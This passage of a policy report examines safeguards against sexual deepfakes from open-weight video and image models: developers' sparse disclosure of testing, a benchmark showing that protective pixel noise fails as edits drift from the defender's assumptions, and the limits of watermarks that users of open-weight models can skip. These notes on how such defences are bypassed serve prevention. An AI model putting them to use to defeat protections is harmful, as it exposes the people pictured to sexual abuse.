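| Stability AI, Stable Video Diffusion and Stable Virtual Camera | None mentioned | None mentioned | Bans them in two sections |
| Tencent, HunyuanVideo | None mentioned | None mentioned | Bans them in one bullet point |
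| NVIDIA, Cosmos | None mentioned | Adversarial tests for sexual content and CSAM | Bans them in one sentence |

Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers, and only the makers of CogVideoX replied. They said they had filtered the training data and tested for sexual content but did not explain how.

A developer may have used safeguards without describing them. Kamachee and colleagues may also have missed descriptions in Chinese, because they read only English-language reports and several of the companies are Chinese. But people who download a model can't rely on a test that nobody has described. Five of the ten families had licences that banned sexual deepfakes, so more developers had told users not to make these images than had published anything about preventing them.

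Cosmos, the only model with published tests for sexual content, accounted for 0.08% of sexual results in the Reddit searches and 6% of the other results. This gap is weak evidence that the tests helped. NVIDIA built Cosmos for training robots and other machines that act in the physical world, so people looking for a sexual video generator had little reason to choose it.

Image-model developers have sometimes disclosed much more than a single sentence. Black Forest Labs' model card for FLUX.1 Kontext, an open-weight image editor released in 2025, describes filtered training data, further training to suppress abusive images, and outside tests that tried to produce them from text and uploaded photographs. However, these tests measure the model only as released. The company has been less open about FLUX Schnell. *Haste Makes Waste?* reports that the company has not disclosed which slower model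 Schnell imitates or the full method used to make it. The researchers therefore could not compare the two models and had to make their own fast version of another FLUX model.

Kamachee and colleagues point out that a company that publishes more about its safeguards invites more criticism than one that publishes nothing, so developers have some reason to stay quiet. A legal duty to publish the same few figures for every capable image model would remove that disadvantage. It would also let researchers compare safeguards with later misuse, which they can rarely do now.

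### Protective noise on photographs

Some researchers have tried to put the safeguard in the photograph instead of the model. Before posting a picture, a woman would run it through a program that makes tiny changes to the pixels. The changes should be invisible to other people but prevent an image model from editing the picture successfully.

*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 648 generated pictures of clothed adults who do not exist. The researchers protected the pictures with four published methods, then had an image model try to undress the people in them. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that software found no nudity or exposed skin.

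The best method scored 0.951 when the edit matched the defender's assumptions exactly, but its score fell to 0.739, 0.457 and then 0.283 as the edit moved further from them. Image-editing software often introduces these ordinary variations by default, and a woman posting a photograph can't know which edit somebody will try.

The other three methods did poorly even under matching conditions. Two scored 0.328 and 0.420 in the basic test, below the 0.489 for unprotected photographs. The third scored higher but left clearly visible noise.

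With three of the methods, the noise also made it harder for face-recognition software to match the edited picture to the original person. A measure of this match, which the main score doesn't include, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1. If people also found the face harder to recognise, the noise might protect the person pictured even when the nudity remained. But noise designed to confuse one AI model may confuse only other AI models, and a classmate could still recognise the girl in the picture.

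The test probably overstates how well these methods work, because it used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the older model they were designed to resist. Noise also does not protect photographs that are already online or that someone else takes. Qiwei and colleagues do not claim that every such defence must fail. For now, though, nobody should tell women that a program can make their photographs safe to post, because a false sense of security could lead them to share more.

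Earlier studies judged protective noise partly by how much it changed the edited picture, pixel by pixel. *BODYBENCH* found that this measure had almost no relationship to whether the person ended up nude (a correlation of −0.16). The noise can change the background, for example, and the result can still be a sexual deepfake. Developers should therefore measure whether the picture is sexual and convincing, and whether the person is recognisable.

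### Labels and watermarks

Labels show viewers that a picture was made by AI, and watermarks are hidden signals in the picture that software can detect. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content. The Act and similar European Union rules do little about the harm caused by a picture that everyone knows is fake.

A reliable watermark could still help some victims. With one, the Australian woman whose manager believed an explicit account was hers could have shown him that an AI model had made the pictures. A watermark could also help police connect images to a particular service and help researchers find out which models nudify services use. Kamachee and colleagues similarly think that tools for tracing where a picture came from improve our understanding of the abuse but do not directly reduce it.

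Open-weight models weaken even these benefits. If a separate program adds the watermark after the model generates the picture, a private user can skip that step, just as they can switch off a filter. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a picture is real. If employers or schools came to treat it as proof, a victim whose deepfake had no watermark would find it even harder to convince them that the picture was fake.
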